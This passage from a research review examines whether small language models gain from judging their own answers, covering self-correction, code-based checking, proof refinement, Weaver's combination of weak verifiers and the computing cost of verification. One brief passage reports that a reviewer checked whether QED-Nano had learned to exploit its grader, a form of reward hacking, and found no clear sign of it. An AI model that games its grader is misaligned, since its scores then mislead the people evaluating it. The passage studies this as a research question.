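On GSM8K, the relative gap rose from 1.6 percent for the smallest model to 14.3 percent for the largest. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. However, they found this trend in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained Qwen models they tested did not show it, and most people use instruction-trained models.

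They also conclude that very small models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, can't improve by judging themselves. Their own figures are less clear, since Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap on GSM8K with seven of the eight judging methods, and the best one reached 4.6 points.

The Sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Yet the models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing, while the largest nearly tripled its accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku. If so, a task that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a particular model to check.

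In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models could recognise facts before they could recall them. This is evidence against the view that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, which some researchers give as the reason judging adds nothing for trivia. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. The gap between recognition and recall usually closed with more training. When they then trained the models on a changed answer, the models gave only the new answer but approved both the old and new ones.

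Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own, which are the ones it is most likely to accept. This may explain why the results differ, though the models and prompts differed too.

Davidson and colleagues also tested much larger models on real facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recalled half of the scores of basketball games from around 2013, accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of altered ones. If it rejected its own mistakes as often as it rejected altered scores, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50 to 87 percent. Smaller versions of such models lost more of their ability to reject false statements, which matters more for a verifier, than of their ability to accept true ones.

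### Why a model approves its own mistakes

Suppose a model is right in 30 percent of its attempts at a problem. As a judge, it accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 correct ones and 42 wrong ones, so

accuracy after filtering = 27 / (27 + 42) = 39 percent

This is the accuracy ceiling described earlier, so more attempts can't raise it. For accuracy to reach 80 percent, the judge could accept only about 10 percent of wrong answers.

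A judge can accept this many wrong answers because the errors in solving and judging have the same cause. On the coat problem, a model that tries to reverse a 20 percent discount by adding 20 percent answers 72. If it judges that answer by solving the problem again, it repeats the mistake and gets 72, which appears to confirm the answer. The model could find the mistake by taking 20 percent off 72, which gives 57.60 instead of 60, but only if it uses that check.

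For example, half of the wrong answers might be careless slips, of which the judge accepts 20 percent. The other half might come from false beliefs, and the judge accepts all of those answers. It would then accept 60 percent of wrong answers overall. More careful judging could catch every slip, but that would raise accuracy after filtering only from 39 to 44 percent. Slips also tend to produce different wrong answers, so a majority vote would reject many of them even without the judge.

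Small models accept too many of their own answers. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, before it was trained to judge answers, accepted 93 percent of its correct answers to mathematics problems but also many wrong ones. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how models judge their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. Better solvers were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to approve those from other families. For reasoning models such as Qwen3, self-verification brought the smallest gains and verification across families the largest. Beliefs shared by the solver and verifier would produce this pattern, but a strong model's remaining mistakes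 may also be harder for any model to spot. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same wrong answers to the model that wrote them and to an equally able model from another family.

Training a model on answers it has approved can entrench mistakes that it makes both when answering and when judging. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 7B on answers it had accepted. The gap almost vanished within two or three rounds, and coverage over many attempts fell. Coverage did not fall when they filtered the answers with an answer key instead.

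Size alone doesn't predict how well a model judges its own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged itself better than a 1.5-billion one, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B differed in reliability from the 7-billion Qwen model despite being similar in size. The comparison covers too few models to establish a general rule.

### Self-correction before and after reasoning training

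In self-correction, a model also tries to fix the mistakes it finds. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
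| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported gains from having models revise their own answers, but Huang and colleagues point out that those studies used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3 percent, because it never revised a correct answer. Without the key, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

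If a model starts with accuracy p, fixes a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pd

GPT-4 starts at 95.5 percent accuracy, so the review raises accuracy only if c, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is more than 21 times d, the share of right answers it spoils. Even a reviewer that rarely spoils a right answer can therefore lower accuracy when most answers are already right.

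Huang and colleagues also compared majority voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers. When each method used nine responses, the debate scored 83.0 percent and majority voting scored 88.2 percent.

These models predate reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Reasoning models often check and revise their work before answering, so some self-correction now happens within a single attempt. They aren't necessarily good judges of finished answers, however. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to assess their own solutions and describes a separate training phase for self-verification.

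In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of small Qwen2.5 models in two ways. They rewarded one copy of each model for correct answers to mathematics problems and another only for correctly judging its own answers. The table shows how often each copy correctly judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

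| Parameters | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve judging. Results from the two smaller models support this, but the 7-billion-parameter model's judging improved by 4.4 points after training to solve problems, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge.

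Training to judge also taught the models to solve problems. Across six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 38.4 percent accuracy, compared with 38.9 percent for the copy trained to solve. The judge's solutions were about a quarter as long, so a search could generate almost four of them with the tokens the other copy would use for one.

The trained judge added less as a verifier. Chen and colleagues combined the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts with a majority vote on MATH-500. Adding the verdicts changed accuracy from 52.2 to 52.4 percent before training, from 54.2 to 53.0 percent after training to solve, and from 55.2 to 56.4 percent after training to judge. The last gain is six problems out of 500. One would expect a gain this small if the judge mostly catches mistakes that the vote already removes.

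Newer small models can gain more on some tasks, as Qwen3.5-9B did when it judged its own attempts at the terminal tasks described earlier. One possible reason is that a terminal record includes the computer's responses, which give the judge evidence that the model didn't generate itself.

### Checking calculations with code

*T1* gives very small models such evidence by having them write programs. In its first experiment, Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters checked calculations that added and subtracted three to ten three-digit numbers. Half of the stated results were wrong, by up to 5 percent. As the calculations got longer, the larger model's accuracy stayed stable but the smaller model's fell sharply. Most of that drop disappeared when the smaller model wrote a program to do the calculation.

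The full method uses models of the same size for every job:

1. Llama-3.2-1B writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A copy trained to check solutions writes four short Python programs for each one. The solution survives if at least one program confirms it.
3. A second verifier scores the surviving solutions. It is either a PRM or a judge that writes a critique before its verdict.
4. A weighted vote with these scores picks the final answer.

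The verifiers were distilled, meaning they were trained on a larger model's output. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini supplied the example programs and critiques, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) from Qwen supplied the step scores. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

| Selection from 64 solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45.8% |
| Judge without distillation | 46.0% |
| Distilled judge | 45.4% |
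| Distilled judge after the code filter | 50.6% |
| Distilled PRM | 47.4% |
| Code filter without a second verifier | 52.4% |
| Distilled PRM after the code filter | 53.2% |

Distillation alone did not make the judge more useful than a vote. In one example, the problem was to find x when half of 3x − 9 equals x + 37. The solution doubled the right side to 2x + 374 instead of 2x + 74 and ended with 383. The distilled judge approved every step, but the checking program solved the equation itself and rejected the answer.

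The accuracy, precision and recall that *T1* reports imply that the distilled judge accepted 78 percent of correct solutions and 18 percent of wrong ones. Adding the code filter cut those figures to 74 and 8 percent. Even without the filter, the judge looks much better than the one in the 39 percent example, yet it did no better than a vote. This is probably because the rates combine easy and hard problems, which makes them a poor guide to how well the judge chooses between two answers to the same problem.

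With 64 attempts per problem, the code filter and the PRM, Llama-3.2-1B beat Llama-3.1-8B answering once per problem at temperature zero. The small model wrote about 76,000 tokens of solutions and checking programs per problem. If the larger model's answer was about as long as one of the small model's, the search used roughly 16 times as much computation as the larger model, not counting the PRM. The search is useful on a device that can't hold the 8-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't save computation.

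The filter also makes mistakes. In one case it rejected the correct answer, 3√3/4, because the program treated two equivalent expressions as unequal. Accuracy fell on geometry and on the hardest level of problems. In the example with 383, the program solved the problem from scratch, so the model might do just as well by writing its solutions in code in the first place.

*T1* also includes a proof that the amount of information a verifier without tools must memorise grows with the cube of the largest number it adds. The proof treats addition as a table of separate facts, but a model could learn the rule instead, so the experiments are better evidence that tools help.

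*T1* checks facts in health, economics and history questions by replacing the code with a search that retrieves three Wikipedia abstracts. The small model then looks for contradictions between the abstracts and the solution. This generally beat the PRM alone, but the results were unstable because the abstracts were often unhelpful. Accuracy rose significantly when GPT-4o wrote a document for each question, though the knowledge then came from a much larger model.

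### A small model that refines its own proofs

Code can check a calculation but not most of the reasoning in a written proof. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, for Olympiad problems. They trained it first on proofs by the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Math-V2, then with reinforcement learning.

Their best search method, RSA, starts by having the model write a batch of proofs. The model then writes each proof in the next batch using a few randomly chosen proofs from the previous batch. After several rounds, a language model compares the final proofs in pairs, and the winner of each pair advances until one proof remains.

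The table compares RSA with two other methods on IMO-ProofBench, a set of Olympiad-style proof problems. Reasoning Cache repeatedly summarises one attempt and continues from the summary. In the DeepSeek Math method, the model grades each of its proofs several times, then uses its own criticism to improve the best ones.

| Method | Average grade | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40.0% | 94,000 |
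| Reasoning Cache | 44.0% | 237,000 |
| DeepSeek Math | 54.0% | 1,606,000 |
| RSA | 56.9% | 2,046,000 |

These large gains came without a sound checker, but they don't measure how good the judge is, because the methods with the largest gains combine selection with rewriting. A model given several flawed proofs may be able to assemble a valid one even if it can't identify the best of them.

A model grading its own answers can also apply the wrong standard. On problems that need only a final answer, the DeepSeek Math method lowered QED-Nano's accuracy from 66.3 to 58.3 percent. Qu and colleagues explain that the method's prompts lead the model to reject solutions that skip details, even when the answer is right, and that the solutions replacing them may look more rigorous but be less accurate. The harm depends on the model, since the same method raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 61.5 to 69.8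 percent.

Larger models did the grading in both training and testing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme worth up to seven points for each training problem, and gpt-oss-20b graded the attempts. On a test sample, gpt-oss-20b's grades differed from Gemini 3 Pro's by about 1.2 points on average, after adjusting for how strict each grader was on each problem. Gemini 3 Pro graded the benchmark proofs.

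An experienced member of the team reread a sample of the proofs and agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's grades on most problems, though the grades were occasionally a little high. The main exception was a proof for a 2025 Olympiad problem, which the team member judged incorrect because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. The team member found no clear sign that QED-Nano had learned to exploit the grader.

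Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.7 percent on IMO-ProofBench, close to QED-Nano's 56.9 percent with RSA, but Gemini 3 Pro graded its own proofs. If it tends to approve its own mistakes, its score is too high. QED-Nano may also have had an advantage, because it trained on marking schemes that Gemini 3 Pro wrote. A blind comparison by human graders would avoid both problems.

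## Building stronger verifiers and counting their cost

Most questions have no proof checker or test suite, and a small model's judgement of its own answers often adds little to a vote among those answers. However, developers have released dozens of reward models and general models that can act as judges. None is reliable alone, but a program can combine their judgements.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built Weaver, a system that combines the scores of several weak verifiers. Averaging the scores works badly because the verifiers differ so much in quality. Among those with up to 8 billion parameters, the best was 34 to 41 points more accurate than the worst, depending on the benchmark. Better verifiers should therefore count for more, but identifying them normally takes thousands of answers already marked right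 or wrong. Weaver uses the correct answers to only about 1 percent of the questions, or 5 to 10 per benchmark.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Weaver works as follows:

1. It rescales every verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, then uses the marked questions to choose a threshold for accepting an answer.
2. It drops verifiers that accept too many or too few answers to be informative.
3. It estimates how often each remaining verifier accepts correct answers (t) and wrong ones (a).
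4. It combines the verdicts into a probability that each answer is correct, and returns the answer with the highest.

The third step relies on how often the judges agree. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, which the marked questions reveal. If judges i and j make independent mistakes, then

chance that i accepts = p t_i + (1 − p) a_i

chance that both accept = p t_i t_j + (1 − p) a_i a_j

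The program can count these acceptances without knowing which answers are right. It then searches for the values of t and a that best fit the counts for every judge and every pair. With three judges, the solution is short. If c_ij measures how much more often judges i and j agree than chance would predict (their covariance), then

(t_1 − a_1)² = c_12 × c_13 / (c_23 × p(1 − p))

A judge that agrees with the others more than they agree with each other therefore gets a high estimate. The equation gives only the square of t − a, so it can't distinguish a good judge from one that is wrong as often as the good judge is right. To tell them apart, Weaver has to assume that most of the judges are better than random.

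The final step extends the odds formula from the section on false positives. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t / a, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t) / (1 − a). Suppose p is 30 percent, judge A accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and judge B accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. An answer that only A accepts has a 39 percent chance of being correct, while an answer that only B accepts has a 10 percent chance. Counting acceptances would give the two answers the same score.

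The table shows average accuracy in percent on MATH-500 and three sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 attempts per question.

| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B, verifiers up to 8B | Llama 3.3 70B, verifiers up to 72B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 57.2 | 72.2 |
| Weaver | 70.0 | 87.7 |
| Perfect verifier | 97.4 | 91.9 |

Weaver closed about a third of the gap between voting and a perfect verifier for the small generator, and about four fifths for the large one. The remaining 27-point gap for the small generator overstates what a better verifier could add, because 100 attempts at a multiple-choice question often include the right option by luck. On GPQA Diamond, the 8-billion-parameter generator had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one (95 percent compared with 81), probably because its guesses were more scattered. On MATH-500, where guessing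 helps less, Weaver reached 80.0 percent with the small generator, compared with coverage of 99.2 percent.

Estimating accuracy from agreement made good use of the few marked questions. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, Weaver averaged 85 percent on three of the benchmarks, while a standard method that learns the weights directly from 1 percent of the questions averaged 66 percent. It's unclear how few marked questions are enough, because one of the paper's tables shows Weaver's average rising from 84.5 to 87.5 percent when the marked share goes from 1 to 5 percent, and another shows no change.

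### Judges that make the same mistakes

Weaver's formula assumes that judges make independent mistakes. Suppose judge B copies judge A from the example above. A's acceptance raises the chance that an answer is correct from 30 to 66 percent. B's acceptance adds no information, but the formula counts it as new evidence and raises the estimate to 90 percent. Judges that share mistakes also agree more often, so Weaver will overestimate their accuracy.

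Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared adding different judges with asking one judge repeatedly. On three benchmarks, the best single reward model averaged 78.2 percent accuracy. Scoring each answer five times with differently worded prompts gave 77.0 percent, while combining the five best reward models gave 82.3 percent. General models acting as judges showed a similar pattern, at 76.9, 75.4 and 81.3 percent. The paper's text describes small gains from repeated scoring, but its table doesn't support that claim.

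Different models can still make the same mistakes, as the judges in Iyengar's experiment on MATH-500 did. Another judge that also makes those mistakes would not help catch them, however accurately a program weighted it.

### What scoring costs

A common estimate of a model's computation, which Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use for generating text, is

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

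A model uses about as many operations per token to read and score an answer as it does to write one. If a 1-billion-parameter model writes 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each, it uses 1.28 × 10^14 operations. An 8-billion-parameter reward model uses another 1.02 × 10^15 to read them all. The total is about 1.15 × 10^15, roughly eight times the 1.4 × 10^14 that a 70-billion-parameter model needs to write one answer of the same length. The table shows how the total depends on the verifier.

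| Selection from the 64 answers | Total operations | Compared with one answer from a 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.3 × 10^14 | 0.9 times |
| 1.5B reward model | 3.2 × 10^14 | 2.3 times |
| 8B reward model | 1.15 × 10^15 | 8 times |
| 70B reward model | 9.1 × 10^15 | 65 times |

With the 8-billion-parameter verifier, scoring takes nearly nine tenths of the computation. The small model could write and score only seven answers with the computation the large model uses to write one.

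Scoring is faster than these counts suggest. A model that generates text produces its tokens one after another, and the processor rereads the model's parameters from memory at each step. A reward model that outputs only a number can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel. *Kinetics* (2025) identifies memory access as a critical bottleneck that research on test-time scaling has largely overlooked. But the device still has to store the verifier, which in the example raises the total from 1 billion parameters to 9 billion.

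A judge that writes a critique loses the advantage of parallel reading. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of verifier on AIME 2025, using a 32-billion-parameter generator. Scoring 32 answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model took 2 percent as much computation as generating them. Having a 32-billion-parameter judge write one critique of each answer took over 50 percent more computation than generating the answers.

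The verifier's scores helped only when combined with votes. Majority voting was right 66.6 percent of the time and best-of-N 60.8 percent, while weighting the votes by score reached 68.8 percent. The 2 percent figure doesn't apply to small generators. It is low because the verifier was much smaller than the generator and read only the final solutions, not the long reasoning before them. If a 1-billion-parameter model wrote short answers and the same verifier read them in full, scoring would take 1.5 times as much computation as generating.

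Weaver uses far more computation. Generating 100 answers with the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 11 times as much computation as generating one equally long answer with the 70-billion-parameter model, and each 8-billion-parameter verifier that reads those answers adds about the same amount again. Weaver scores 70.0 percent, only slightly better than the 68.4 percent the larger model scores in one attempt.

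To reduce the computation required, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single verifier with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined probabilities. They report a reduction of up to 99.97 percent, but their totals fall from 35.35 × 10^18 to 1.01 × 10^18 operations per question, which is a reduction of about 97 percent. The higher figure may leave out the computation used to generate the answers.

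The small verifier kept most of the accuracy, but only after training on most of the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 71.8 percent when its training data covered 80 percent of the questions, compared with 73.2 percent for the full system. With 5 percent of the questions, it scored 42.6 percent, about the same as a single attempt. The training needs no answer key beyond Weaver's own, but someone has to run all the large verifiers on hundreds of similar questions first. The experiment used only answers from the 70-billion-parameter generator, so it doesn't show that the small verifier would work for a small generator.

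### More answers or more checking

With a fixed budget, every check leaves less computation for new answers. Singhi and colleagues studied this trade-off by having one model both solve problems and write critiques of its solutions. They allowed each critique twice as many tokens as a solution, so the cost of S solutions with V critiques each, measured in solutions, is

cost = S × (1 + 2V)

For example, 16 solutions with 4 critiques each cost as much as 144 solutions with none.

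On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 critiques per solution matched majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. But with the critiques counted, it needed 8 times as much computation as voting. Beating the best voting result by 3.8 percent, or about five problems at most, took 128 times as much. Qwen2.5-7B needed 512 times as much for a gain of 5.4 percent.

Critiques helped more on hard problems. On AIME 2024, they nearly doubled the accuracy of voting but used 256 times as much computation. Training Llama-3.1-8B on critiques by GPT-4o improved its own critiques, so it reached the same accuracy as the untrained version with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation.

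The best split between solutions and critiques changes slowly with the budget, C. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, a program should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

These results suggest that verifier quality does not always matter more than sampling. For a small model that checks its own work in writing, generating more answers is the better use of computation until voting stops improving, which happened at about 128 solutions here. After that, only better selection helps. The right choice may also differ between questions. *BudgetVerify* (2026), which covers finance questions, trains a router to pick a verification method for each question based on the method's cost and likely success.

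### When checking is cheaper than finding

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measures how much work checking saves for agents that answer questions by searching the web. One question asks for a 1992 video game whose series meets several conditions, such as the fifth game being the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game could require looking through hundreds of candidates, but checking a proposed answer takes only a few searches.

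The table shows the average number of searches each model made to find an answer and to check one. BrowseComp contains questions like the one about the game, and GAIA is a more general test of tool use. All three models are very large. Qwen3-2507, for example, has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion of them for each token.

| Model | BrowseComp, find | BrowseComp, check | GAIA, find | GAIA, check |
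|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |

Checking an answer took a quarter to half as much effort as finding one on BrowseComp, but on GAIA, K2 needed almost as much effort to check as to find. On a third benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, Zeng and colleagues judged finding and checking about equally hard and used no verifier for these three models. When an answer takes only a few searches to find, checking it means repeating most of them.

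On 100 BrowseComp questions, a vote over 8 attempts by GLM-4.5 was right 35.7 percent of the time. Raising the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more searches per question and raised accuracy to 40.8 percent. Checking the original 8 attempts instead took about 100 more searches per question, and weighting the vote by the results raised accuracy to 45 percent. These totals imply about 23 searches for each new attempt and 12 or 13 for each check, so checking took fewer searches both because there were 8 checks rather than 24 new attempts and because each check took about half as many searches.

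A task can be too hard for a smaller model to check even when checking takes little compute. Tongyi DeepResearch, which activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, answered 43 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly in one attempt. It reached 69 percent with 16 attempts and a weighted vote, but the much larger GLM-4.5 did the checking because Tongyi DeepResearch was a poor verifier.

### Whether a better verifier closes the gap

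Improving the verifier may not bring a small model closer to a large one, because the large model can use a strong verifier too. The 70-billion-parameter generator led the 8-billion-parameter one by 15.0 points with majority voting and by 17.7 with Weaver. But the large generator also had larger verifiers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to verify answers from different generators and measured the average accuracy of the answers it accepted. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, verification cut Gemma 2 27B's lead over Gemma 2 9B from 10.3 to 2.5 points. Across the full sets of problems, it cut most such leads by 30 to 50 percent. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the weakest generators gained most from large PRMs.

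One reason is that weaker models' mistakes are easier to spot. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often contradict themselves, while stronger ones build a consistent argument on an early error.

The odds formula gives another reason, and it also shows that the same verifier can narrow the gap between a small and a large model on easy problems and widen it on hard ones. Suppose a verifier is ten times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, whichever model wrote it. If the small model is right 30 percent of the time and the large one 60 percent, their accepted answers are right 81 and 94 percent of the time, so the gap falls from 30 points to 13. On a harder problem, where the models are right 1 and 10 percent of the time, their accepted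 answers are right 9 and 53 percent of the time, so the gap grows from 9 points to 43.

A larger judge may not help much on hard problems either. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier narrowed on the hardest problems, where neither improved accuracy much. Judges often solve a problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39 percent of the critiques that rejected a correct answer contained this kind of mistake.
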